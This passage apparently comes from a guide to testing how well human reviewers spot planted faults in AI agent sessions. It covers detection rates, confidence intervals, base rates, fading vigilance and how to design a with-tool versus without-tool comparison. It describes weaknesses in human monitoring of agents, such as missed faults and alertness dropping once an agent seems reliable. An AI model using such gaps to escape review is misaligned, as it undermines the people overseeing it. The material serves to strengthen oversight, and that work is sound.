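| 10 sessions with a planted fault | 6 | 4 |
| 10 sound sessions | 2 | 8 |

The reader found 60% of the faults and raised a false alarm in 20% of the sound sessions. With so few cases, both figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88% for the find rate and 3% to 56% for false alarms. Someone who usually finds only about a quarter of such faults, or almost nine in ten, could occasionally score six out of ten by luck. A person who picked eight of the 20 sessions at random would catch at least six of the faulty ones about once in twelve tries. It would therefore be unfair to rank colleagues on a test like this.

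The result also can't be applied directly to everyday work, where faults are probably much rarer. If 5 of 100 sessions had a fault, the same rates would give 3 correct warnings and 19 false alarms, so only about one warning in seven would be real.

Readers are also likely to be more alert during the test than in their everyday work. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but the drop suggests that alertness can fade quickly once the agent seems to be working properly.

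### Comparing sessions with and without the tool

Finding six out of ten faults doesn't show whether a context tool helps. If the reader had a tool that flags outdated instructions, the tool may have found all six and the reader only copied its warnings. The faults may also have been unusually easy or hard to find. In the same experiment, the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

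So each reader should do half the sessions with the tool and half without it, with five planted faults in each half. Different readers should get the tool for different sessions, so that every fault is tested both with and without it. Half the readers should start with the tool, because people may improve as they go. Some of the faults should be ones the tool is known to miss, to show whether readers still look for problems when it gives no warning.

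This makes the numbers even smaller. If four of the six finds came with the tool and two without it, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Even a split of five to one would only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 40% and 60%, a team would need roughly 95 faulty sessions in each condition. Twenty readers would provide enough, but the reading would take about 67 hours. A small team will probably benefit more from using the test as practice, provided that readers learn straight afterwards what they missed.

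To find out whether a skill is fading, the team would have to repeat the test after several months with new sessions of similar difficulty. A stable score with the tool and a falling score without it would be worrying, and that pattern might never show up in the team's everyday results. The team would also need a comparison group that hadn't used the tool in the meantime, because harder sessions or less interest in the test could lower everyone's scores.
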